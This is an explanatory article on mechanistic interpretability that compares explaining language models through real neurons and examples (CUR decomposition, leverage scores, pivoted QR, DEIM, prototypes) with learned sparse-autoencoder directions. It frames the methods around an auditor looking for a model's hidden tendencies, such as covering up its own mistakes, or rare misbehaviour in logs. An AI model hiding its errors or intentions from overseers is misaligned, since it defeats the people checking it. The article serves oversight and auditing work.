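# Explaining neural networks with real neurons and examples, or with learned directions

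## Neurons, examples and learned directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern each layer, and nobody specifies what the layers should compute. Interpretability is the field that studies what they compute after training. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs, and they must decide early what their explanations will refer to. An explanation can refer to things that already exist, such as the network's own neurons or data that passed through it. It can also refer to patterns across many neurons, which researchers find by training a second model on the network's activity.

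The choice matters most when someone has to rely on the explanation. For example, an auditor may have to say whether a language model has a hidden tendency, such as covering up its own mistakes, and give evidence that someone else can check. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that behavioural tests, such as questioning the model, can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The survey lists intentions hidden from a model's outputs among the cases that most need internal evidence, but warns that such evidence takes substantial resources to obtain and is often incomplete.

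### The activation matrix

Researchers record a network's internal activity in a table called the activation matrix. Each row represents one example, which for a language model is usually one token (a word or part of a word) in its context. Each column represents one neuron, and each entry is that neuron's activity on that example. A real matrix can have more than ten thousand columns for a single layer and millions of rows. Here is a tiny one with invented numbers, plus an extra column on the right that combines the activities of two of the neurons.

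| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 0.8 × Neuron 1 − 0.6 × Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| "Lyon" | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| "seven" | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "nine" | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "of" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

One way to explain this layer is to pick out a column, which is a neuron. Neuron 2 is a good choice because it is active only on number words. Neuron 1 is a worse choice because it is active on both cities and numbers. Another way is to pick out a row, which is an example, and let it stand for similar rows, as "Paris" could stand for "Lyon" here. A real example used this way is called a prototype. The CUR decomposition, a method from linear algebra, combines both approaches by approximating a whole matrix from a few of its actual columns and rows.

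The mixed column on the right is active only on cities, unlike any single neuron in the table. Its weights are hand-picked, but in practice a second model learns such weights from a very large activation matrix. The result is called a learned direction because the weights, taken as coordinates, define a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. The full set of learned directions for a layer is its dictionary.

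### What counts as a neuron

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately.

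A plain MLP block multiplies the stream vector $x$ by a matrix of input weights, which gives one number per neuron. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each of those numbers on its own. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A second matrix converts the result back to the width of the stream:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

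The neurons are the coordinates of $h$, after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix.

Many recent models, including those in the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, use a gated version. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, explain, each gated neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies two numbers together:

$$h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

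Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that gives small negative values for negative inputs, and Gemma uses a similar function. Either factor can be positive or negative, so there are four sign combinations, and a single column of the matrix can correspond to quite different behaviours. Gerstner and Schütze examine one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens the gate was positive and the other factor negative, and in the strongest of these cases the next word was usually some other adverb, like "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection with "again" appeared only when both factors were negative, 17.34% of the time, for example on the word "once" in "once again", so looking only at the neuron's largest positive values would have missed it.

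Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, handle gating by counting each neuron as two units, one for positive activity and one for negative. They argue that at high activity each unit is selective for a single input direction: $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for the positive unit and $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for the negative one. This seems reasonable for strong activations, but it would not solve the "again" case. Two negative factors give a positive product, so the split would group those tokens with the unrelated ones where both factors are positive.

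### Where a single coordinate means something

Columns are worth studying individually only if something about the network distinguishes them from all the other directions in the same space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such coordinates a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them.

In an MLP block, the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes different from other directions because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes.

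The residual stream has no such step. Every block takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically but uses different coordinates. According to *ARO* (2026), the equivalence is exact for models that use RMSNorm, a common rescaling step, as long as the same rotation applies to the token encodings, every layer and the final output matrix. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a small language model, and its test loss barely changed. In theory, then, "coordinate 57 of the residual stream" has no special meaning, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

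In a trained model with 200 million parameters, however, the same three researchers found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values that a rotation-neutral system should not produce. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. This makes no difference to the final model under plain gradient descent, but changes it under Adam.

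So far, this probably doesn't make the odd coordinates very useful for explanation. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), earlier work had characterised them only as statistical anomalies, without a functional role. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise locates privileged axes in a transformer's MLP and attention branches, not in the residual stream.

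In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour. The circuits they built from the MLP's hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those they built from its outputs, one matrix multiplication later. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the difference. An auditor who wants to select real columns should therefore take them from the hidden activations. Real rows can safely be selected anywhere, because a rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

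### Why researchers turned to learned directions

A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but a neuron may still respond to several seemingly unrelated things, as Neuron 1 in the table does. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on its activity must change the behaviour that goes with each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

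The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. In experiments from the 2022 paper "Toy Models of Superposition", a tiny model had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model represented only the two most important. When each feature was usually absent, the model represented additional features at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

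A neuron can be mixed without superposition. The table above has three neurons and three kinds of token, so nothing in it is in superposition, yet Neuron 1 is mixed. Bricken and colleagues also show with a short calculation that training can favour mixing. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and must tell apart four equally common situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, so the mixed neuron gives better predictions.

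The move away from neurons took about three years. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues launched the "Circuits" programme, which treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. In vision models, many of these features were single neurons, such as curve detectors. Language models were harder to interpret this way. The 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of its main analysis, and the group reported limited success in finding individual neurons they could interpret. The toy models of September 2022 suggested superposition as a reason. Researchers at Anthropic then tried to train networks without superposition, but individual neurons stayed polysemantic. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues instead left the network unchanged and trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each token's activity from a few entries in a long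 list of learned directions. The run they studied most closely produced 4,096 directions from a layer with 512 neurons, and these directions were easier to interpret than the neurons. Much of the field followed, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) described breaking a network into its neurons, attention heads or layers as the naive approach.

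### Three things to ask of an explanation

An auditor needs more than a readable description of the network, because such a description can be wrong, or correct but impossible for anyone else to confirm.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. The auditor's question is: if only the units in this explanation keep working normally, does the tendency remain? Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting a unit's activity to zero or to its average. Arora and colleagues ablate every unit outside a circuit $C$ and measure some quantity $m$, such as the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. They compare the result with the intact model $M$ and with a model in which they ablate everything, written $\varnothing$:

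$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the preference is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.65 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.9. They also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit itself, which can expose a back-up mechanism that the explanation left out. Both tests need a behaviour to measure, so when the tendency is hidden, the auditor has to find an input that brings it out.

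Stability is the degree to which repeating the procedure with a different random seed or a fresh sample of text gives an explanation with the same units. This is a pressing concern when training a dictionary, which starts from random weights. Selecting neurons need not involve a random start, but the selection can still change with the examples used to build the matrix.

Auditability is how easily an outside party can re-derive and check an explanation from archived materials. A layer number and a column number identify a neuron in the model's own weights, so the archive needs only those numbers, the recorded data and the selection code in addition to the model. For a learned direction, the archive also needs the second model, and preferably everything required to train it again. An auditable explanation can still be false, but an outsider can discover that.

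### The dispute

Part of the case for real units rests on problems with learned dictionaries. A dictionary is a trained approximation, and Arora and colleagues object that it leaves an error term nobody can interpret. Using one to follow a model through its training also takes extra computation, whereas the neurons are already there at every stage. Barez and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to learned features, caution that many of those from sparse autoencoders may be illusory or play no causal role.

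However, neurons do mix meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a learned feature, but that neurons did noticeably worse when weaker activations were included. This matters to an auditor because a hidden tendency may show up in weaker activations too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also found small groups of neurons that explained part of the computation, but on only 10.3% of new prompts.

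Some of the disagreement is about words. Barez and colleagues note that a concept inside a network need not have a natural human description, so a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of things may be responding to one concept that people have no name for. Neurons and learned directions also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders, which are learned stand-ins for MLP layers, and found that roughly half of the active features in the later layers were close copies of single neurons.

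## Selecting neurons with CUR and leverage scores

An auditor who prefers real neurons to learned directions still has to decide which ones to look at. A single MLP layer of Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons, and an explanation that lists them all explains very little. One way to choose is to ask which few columns of the activation matrix would let someone rebuild the rest. Mathematicians call this column subset selection, and the CUR decomposition extends it to rows. It approximates a matrix $A$ as

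$$A \approx CUR$$

where $C$ holds some of the actual columns, $R$ holds some of the actual rows, and $U$ is a small matrix that joins them. *A literature survey of matrix methods for data science* (2019) notes that $C$ and $R$ inherit properties of the data such as sparsity and non-negativity. For ReLU neurons, this means that every selected column is a pattern of activity the network really produces. Standard methods of approximation usually give patterns with negative entries, which no ReLU neuron can have.

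### The procedure

The researcher first runs text through the model and records the layer's activations in a matrix $A$. If the neurons are gated, it probably makes sense to split each column into its positive and negative parts, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do.

The next decision is whether to centre the columns (subtract each neuron's average) and scale them (divide by each neuron's typical size). Without centring, the largest pattern in the matrix is often the layer's average activity. Without scaling, neurons with large activations dominate.

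The researcher then chooses a rank $k$, which is the number of patterns to keep, and computes the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$A \approx A_k = P_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$$

Each column of $V_k$ is a right singular vector, a pattern with one weight per neuron. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$ gives the strength of each pattern, and $P_k$ gives how much of each pattern each token contains. No matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $A$ than the product $P_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$ in the Frobenius norm, written $\|\cdot\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. People often choose the smallest $k$ that keeps a set share of the squared activation, such as 99%.

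The researcher can compute the scores without holding a recording of millions of tokens in memory. The right singular vectors are the leading eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, which can be summed batch by batch. This matrix has one row and one column per neuron, regardless of the number of tokens. According to *Union of Intersections (UoI) for Interpretable Data Driven Discovery and Prediction* (2017), random projections also give good approximations to the scores without a full SVD.

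The leverage score of neuron $j$ is the sum of its squared entries in the top $k$ right singular vectors:

$$\ell_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (V_k)_{ji}^2$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to $k$. *Contrastive CUR* (2025) notes that they are the diagonal entries of the projection matrix onto the space of the top $k$ patterns. A neuron scores 1 if its axis lies in that space and 0 if its axis is perpendicular to it.

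With the scores in hand, the researcher either draws columns at random, giving neuron $j$ a probability of $\ell_j/k$ on each draw, or takes the columns with the highest scores. The same steps applied to $P_k$ select rows. The remaining task is to solve for $U$, and the usual choice is

$$U = C^{+} A R^{+}$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that gives least-squares solutions. Hamm and Huang (2019), in *Perspectives on CUR Decompositions*, explain that this choice minimises the Frobenius error for a given $C$ and $R$. A second version takes the small block of entries where the selected rows and columns cross, and uses its pseudoinverse as the middle matrix. The two versions agree when the selected rows and columns capture $A$ exactly, but otherwise they can differ. Hamm and Huang use the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and select the first column and the first row. The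 least-squares version fills all four places with 1.25, for a squared error of 0.75. The crossing version fills them with 1, for a squared error of 1, but it reproduces the selected row and column exactly. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) gives the two versions separate names, projection and cross approximations, and an archive meant for outside checking should record which one the researcher used.

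Someone who only wants neurons can leave out the rows. Then $A \approx CX$ with $X = C^{+}A$, and each omitted neuron is approximated by a weighted sum of the selected ones.

Finally, the researcher reports the relative error, $\|A - CUR\|_F / \|A\|_F$, next to the same figure for $A_k$. The difference between them is the extra error from requiring real columns. It is better to measure both on tokens that were not used in the selection.

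In the previous section's small table of city and number words, the three neurons have leverage scores of about 0.66, 0.34 and 0.00 at $k=1$ without centring. Neuron 1, which mixes cities and numbers, scores highest, and the neuron for numbers alone scores about half as much. A mixed neuron can be very useful for rebuilding a matrix, so a high leverage score doesn't show that a neuron has a single clear meaning.

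### Reconstruction and causal importance

For example, a layer might have three neurons and four inputs. Its output is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, with output weights of 1, 1 and 100.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

The first right singular vector is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second is $(0, 0, 1)$. The leverage scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0) at $k=1$ and (1/2, 1/2, 1) at $k=2$. Neurons 1 and 2 are duplicates, so each gets half the score it would have without the other. Neuron 3's score rises from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest, when $k$ goes from 1 to 2. Keeping 99% of the squared activation requires only $k=1$, while keeping 99.9% requires $k=2$.

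If the researcher stops at $k=1$ and drops Neuron 3, the reduced layer keeps 99.5% of the total squared activation, because Neuron 3 contributes only 0.02 of the 4.02. But the layer's output on inputs 3 and 4 falls from 10 to 0, which removes 96% of the squared output.

If each column is centred to have an average of zero, Neuron 3 equals −0.1 times Neuron 1, because it is active exactly when Neuron 1 is not. A single column can now rebuild the whole centred matrix without error, and Neuron 3's leverage score is about 0.005. Yet Neuron 3 still produces the entire output on inputs 3 and 4, so ablating it would remove that output. Even perfect reconstruction therefore does not establish that the selected neurons are the causally important ones.

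The same thing can happen to a neuron that fires rarely rather than weakly. A neuron that fires at strength 1 on one token in 10,000 contributes 1/5,000 as much squared activation as one that fires at the same strength on half of all tokens. Many tendencies an auditor looks for are presumably rare in ordinary text.

The auditor can bring the scores closer to what they want by multiplying each column by its output weight before the SVD, which gives Neuron 3 a score of 1 even at $k=1$. This works here because the output is one linear step away. In a language model, a neuron's effect passes through many later layers, so a researcher has to trace it or intervene to measure it. Another option, *contrastive CUR*, comes from case-control studies in medicine. It computes leverage scores separately in a foreground group and a background group, and selects the features that stand out in the foreground.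 An auditor could use prompts that bring out a suspected behaviour as the foreground and ordinary prompts as the background. That would help with rare behaviours, but it would still select neurons that accompany the behaviour along with those that cause it.

### How many columns the guarantees require

Earlier random methods drew each column with probability proportional to its squared length. In the example, this gives Neuron 3 a 0.5% chance on each draw, compared with 50% using leverage scores at $k=2$. Sampling this way gave weak guarantees. The error could exceed that of $A_k$ by a fixed fraction of the size of the whole matrix, however closely $A_k$ approximated the matrix.

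Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2007), in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, replaced lengths with leverage scores and proved a much tighter bound:

$$\|A - CC^{+}A\|_F \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|A - A_k\|_F$$

The number of columns needed grows in proportion to $k \log k / \varepsilon^2$ if the researcher lets the exact count vary from run to run, and to $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ if it has to be fixed in advance. The same $(1+\varepsilon)$ bound holds for a full CUR decomposition, but if the method selects $c$ columns it then needs on the order of $c \log c / \varepsilon^2$ rows. Two years later Mahoney and Drineas (2009), in *CUR matrix decompositions for improved data analysis*, used the least-squares $U$ and obtained

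$$\|A - CUR\|_F \le (2+\varepsilon)\,\|A - A_k\|_F$$

with on the order of $k \log k/\varepsilon^2$ columns and equally many rows. The 2 appears because the proof adds the error from keeping only some columns to the error from keeping only some rows, and each of these is at most $(1+\varepsilon/2)$ times the error of $A_k$.

$k$ draws are not enough. In the example at $k=2$, the two draws have to include Neuron 3 and one of the duplicates, which happens only half the time. Both draws land on Neuron 3 a quarter of the time, and both land on the duplicates in the remaining quarter.

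The constants hidden in these bounds are large. For the fixed-count version, Drineas and colleagues give a figure of $3200k^2/\varepsilon^2$ columns for a 70% chance of success. Even at $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$ this is 12,800, more than all the neurons in a Llama-2 7B layer. Far fewer columns usually do well in practice, and a researcher can repeat the draw several times and keep the set with the smallest error. But for a layer of this size, the theorem is mostly useful for showing how the required number of columns scales, and the researcher has to measure the error.

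These bounds also apply only to random sampling, not to the simpler practice of taking the neurons with the top scores. Suppose a layer spreads one pattern evenly over fifty neurons. Each gets a score of about 0.02 from that pattern, so taking the top scores may leave out all fifty. Random sampling would pick one of the fifty as often as it picks a single neuron with a score of 1. Superposition should produce spread-out patterns like this, so this is a serious weakness of ranking neurons by score in language models.

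### Pivoted QR and DEIM

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) describes finding the best set of columns as a variant of a problem known to be NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known. Practitioners therefore use approximate methods, such as leverage sampling.

Pivoted QR is a greedy method. It picks the longest column, subtracts the part of every other column that the pick predicts, and repeats with the remainders. In the example it takes Neuron 1 first. The subtraction leaves nothing of Neuron 2, so the next pick is Neuron 3. The result is an interpolative decomposition, which writes each omitted column as a weighted sum of the selected ones. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (Chee, Damle and colleagues, 2022) found that a pivoted QR algorithm from 1965 worked well on neural networks, even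 though its worst-case bounds are loose. The method also estimates the error as it runs, by dividing the length of the longest remainder by the length of the first pick. For Neuron 3 this ratio is 0.1, so a tolerance of 5% would keep it and one of 20% would drop it.

Drineas and colleagues compare their method with a randomised interpolative decomposition by Martinsson, Rokhlin and Tygert, which needs only $k+20$ columns but has a weaker guarantee. Its error bound includes a factor that grows with the number of rows, so on a large matrix the permitted error could be larger than the norm of the matrix.

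DEIM, the discrete empirical interpolation method, picks one neuron for each singular vector. The first is the neuron with the largest entry in the first singular vector. For each later vector, DEIM subtracts the combination of earlier vectors that matches it at the neurons already picked, then picks the neuron with the largest remaining entry. *CURing Large Models* (Park and Moon, 2025) uses DEIM because it needs exactly $r$ columns for rank $r$, while random sampling needs more. The bound the paper cites for DEIM contains a factor of up to $2^r$, which is about $10^{77}$ at the paper's rank of 256, so here too only measurement can show that the method works.

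| Method | What it picks | Two picks from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage sampling, $k=2$ | Random columns, weighted by score | Neuron 3 and a duplicate, half the time |
| Leverage ranking, $k=2$ | The highest scores | Neuron 3 and a duplicate |
| Pivoted QR | The longest remainder at each step | A duplicate, then Neuron 3 |
| DEIM | One column per singular vector | A duplicate, then Neuron 3 |

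The last three have an advantage in an audit because an outside party with the same matrix and settings should get the same neurons, apart from ties. However, QR and DEIM can skip duplicates, which is a drawback when the aim is explanation. The choice between Neuron 1 and Neuron 2 is arbitrary, and a report that names only Neuron 1 would imply that Neuron 2 does nothing. Ablating Neuron 1 would lower the output on inputs 1 and 2 from 2 to 1, because Neuron 2 would still contribute. The report should therefore list the near-copies of each selected neuron, which a researcher can find in the matrix $X$.

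### Genes and neurons

The original argument for using real columns came largely from genetics. Biologists often store the activity of thousands of genes in a matrix and summarise it with an SVD, whose singular vectors are known as "eigengenes". Drineas and colleagues observe that biologists typically understand a single gene but not "a linear combination of 6000 genes". They cite three biologists, Kuruvilla, Park and Schreiber, who had called such vectors "completely artificial" and wished for a basis made of actual measurements. Singular vectors of data about people have the same problem. One might be half of age, minus 0.71 of height, plus half of income, and it isn't clear what that would measure. Mahoney and Drineas warned against reification, which here means treating an eigengene as though it were something in the cell. CUR avoids this because $C$ and $R$ contain only real genes and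 real patients.

Krinsman (2022), in *Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics*, finds this convincing but points out that $U$ is now the matrix that is hard to interpret. The middle matrix of an SVD is diagonal, and each entry gives the strength of one pattern, whereas the middle matrix of a CUR decomposition need not have any particular structure, and its entries may have no meaningful interpretation. Krinsman sees the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between interpretable outer matrices and an interpretable middle one.

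How much this reply matters depends on what the explanation claims. The claim that these 500 neurons are active on these inputs doesn't use $U$, but the claim that they account for the layer depends on the joining weights. With 500 neurons selected from 11,008, the matrix $X$ needs about 5.3 million weights to express the others. The explanation also leaves a remainder, $A - CX$, that nobody has interpreted, and Arora and colleagues make the same complaint about learned dictionaries.

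A further weakness of the analogy with genes is that neurons lack the independent research that makes genes interpretable. Mahoney and Drineas claimed that selected columns are interpretable only "to the extent that the original data points and/or features are interpretable", in a passage that *Make the most of what you have* reprints. Genes meet this condition well because biologists have studied them individually by other means. For example, *Identifying Influential Entries in a Matrix* (2013) applied a related score to single entries of a cancer data set. The top 100 entries repeatedly involved just seven genes, three of which also appeared in an independent list of the 159 genes that best separated two types of lung cancer from normal lung tissue. With a neuron, somebody still has to work out what it responds to, and it may well turn out to be polysemantic.

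### What selection has achieved in networks

Most applications of these methods to neural networks aim to make the network smaller. Chee and colleagues record the activations of a layer, run pivoted QR, and delete the neurons it does not select. They then add the lost neurons' contribution back through the weights of the survivors. If $W$ holds the layer's input weights, $g$ is the nonlinearity, $B$ holds the output weights and $I$ is the selected set, the replacement is

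$$B^\top g(W^\top x) \approx (TB)^\top g(W_I^\top x)$$

where $T$ is the matrix that expresses all neurons in terms of the selected ones. The trick depends on using real neurons. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, one can delete a neuron before or after the nonlinearity with the same result. A singular vector mixes neurons after the nonlinearity, and there is no obvious way to trace that mixture back to a smaller set of input weights.

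They tested the method by halving the arithmetic operations in VGG16, an image classifier. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the smaller network gave the same answer as the original, right or wrong. With 60 rounds of further training, the network pruned by interpolative decomposition agreed with the original on 97.3% of test images. A network pruned by removing small weights, with 200 rounds of further training, was slightly more accurate but agreed on only 93.2%. Two full-size networks trained separately from scratch agreed on 93.0%. So the conventionally pruned network was hardly more similar to the original than a separately trained network would be, while the network built from selected neurons preserved a good part of the original's specific behavior.

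In another experiment, more relevant to rare behaviours, the researchers removed one of the ten image classes from the pruning data and again cut the network to half its operations. Pruning by interpolative decomposition lowered accuracy on the missing class by only a few percentage points. Pruning by weight magnitude eliminated nearly all accuracy on that class, and further training without the class did not restore it. This is encouraging for an auditor whose recordings may lack the behaviour, although an image class that shares edges and textures with the other nine is probably an easier case than a hidden tendency in a language model.

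Results on language models are more modest. In *STAT*, Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to neurons and attention heads. For Llama-2 7B, they used 256 text samples of 4,096 tokens each and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without further training, cutting the model from 6.74 to 6.30 billion parameters raised perplexity from 5.12 to 5.62. Cutting it to 5.87 billion, a 13% reduction, raised perplexity to 6.43, a 26% increase.

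A competing method in their comparison, LLM Surgeon, reached a lower perplexity of 6.18 with a smaller model of about 5.39 billion parameters. It uses both activations and gradients, which carry information about how each part of the model affects its predictions. This fits the three-neuron example, but LLM Surgeon also differs from STAT in other ways, such as pruning in many small steps. It took 17 hours on four large processors, while STAT took two and a half hours on one.

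Park and Moon applied CUR to the weight matrices rather than to recorded activations. They multiplied the size of each weight by the size of the activity that reaches it, used DEIM on the resulting table to choose rows and columns, and copied them from the original weights. Compressing ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B took 129 seconds and reduced the model from 8.03 to 7.32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 67.3% to 64.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Perplexity on web text rose from 23.8 to 77.3, then dropped to 17.6, better than the original, after they trained only the $U$ matrices to imitate the original model. That is good for compression but a bad sign for explaining the original model, since the compressed model has evidently learned something the original did not contain.

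The choice of matrix also limits what the selected units can mean. In the gate matrix of an MLP block, each column corresponds to one neuron and each row to one coordinate of the residual stream. Those coordinates are largely arbitrary, so the selected rows are real parts of the matrix but not natural units of explanation.

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in some range, which is easier for small networks. To make networks smaller, Chau and colleagues replaced each removed neuron with a linear combination of the neurons they kept, called the basis, and tested this on standard image data sets. Choosing the basis from activations worked better than choosing it from weights, and linear combinations allowed larger reductions than replacing each group of similar neurons with one member. Keeping the neurons whose activity varied most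 gave results similar to those of a greedy search in far less time, so how the neurons are chosen may matter less than using linear combinations to replace the rest. They also proved a bound on the resulting error, but describe it as not yet very practical. On images they had not used to build the smaller network, the error stayed close to or below the error on the images they had used, but this doesn't provide the guarantee for every input required for verification.

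The corrections make all of these results hard to interpret as tests of an explanation. Chee and colleagues give the surviving neurons new output weights to compensate for the removed ones, so a pruned network can match the original closely even if the surviving neurons played only a small part in the original computation. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, leave a circuit's weights unchanged when they ablate the other neurons to measure its faithfulness.

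The evidence for using leverage-selected neurons as explanations therefore comes from compression. None of these studies tested whether people could predict or understand the network's behaviour better with the selected neurons than with randomly chosen ones. Park and Moon come closest in a short discussion, where they report that activity in the selected columns closely matches that of the original model and suggest that existing interpretations of the network would still apply. Some of that match is guaranteed because the columns are copies of the original weights.

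## Selecting examples as prototypes

The rows that a CUR decomposition selects are real examples, but whether they are good ones to show someone depends on what that person wants to know. An auditor reading a language model's logs may want prototypes, to see what its inputs are usually like. The auditor may also want to see the inputs that the prototypes represent badly, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call criticisms in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. An auditor who wants to know which training examples caused one alarming output needs a measure of influence instead of prototypes, because a typical example may have had far less effect on that output than a strange one.

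### Typical and rare inputs

Suppose a log contains ten inputs, eight of type A and two of type B. Type A might be ordinary requests, and type B might be requests on which the model misbehaves. Two inputs have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise.

Row leverage favours the rare type. At rank 2, each type corresponds to one singular vector, and the scores within each type add up to 1. Each A therefore scores 1/8 and each B scores 1/2, so leverage sampling picks type B half the time, although only a fifth of the log is type B. This is sensible for rebuilding a matrix but gives a distorted picture of the typical input. The scores also change with the rank, as they do for neurons, and each B scores 0 at rank 1.

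K-medoids, an older method for finding typical examples, chooses $k$ real examples, called medoids, to minimize the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid. The better-known k-means method uses averages as its centres, which may not match any real example. A common k-medoids algorithm starts with any $k$ examples, swaps a medoid for another example if that lowers the total, and stops when no swap helps. If distance is 1 minus similarity, one A medoid leaves a total distance of 2, and one B medoid leaves 8. With two medoids, one of each type brings the total to 0, so k-medoids includes the rare type once $k$ is 2.

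Kim and colleagues' method, MMD-critic, instead tries to make the prototypes as a group resemble the data as a group. It measures the difference with the squared maximum mean discrepancy. For $m$ prototypes $z$, $n$ data points $x$ and a similarity function $s$, this is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} s(z_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} s(z_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} s(x_i,x_j)$$

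The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, the middle is twice the average similarity between prototypes and data, and the last is the average similarity among the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the greedy search, which starts with an empty list, tries every data point, and adds the one that lowers the discrepancy most. Here are the terms for the ten inputs.

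| Prototypes | First term | Middle term | Last term | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 1 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| A, A, B | 0.556 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.036 |

The first pick is an A. The second is also an A, because a set that is half B is further from the true proportions than a set with no B. The third pick is the first of type B.

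This delay gets much longer as the rare type gets rarer. If the rare type makes up a share $q$ of the data and all the other inputs are alike, it enters the list only when the number of prototypes exceeds $1/(2q)$. To find misconduct that occurs on one input in 10,000, the auditor would have to read more than 5,000 prototypes, nearly all showing the same ordinary behaviour. Real logs contain many types of ordinary input, so the exact number would differ, but a short list of prototypes is a poor way to find rare misconduct.

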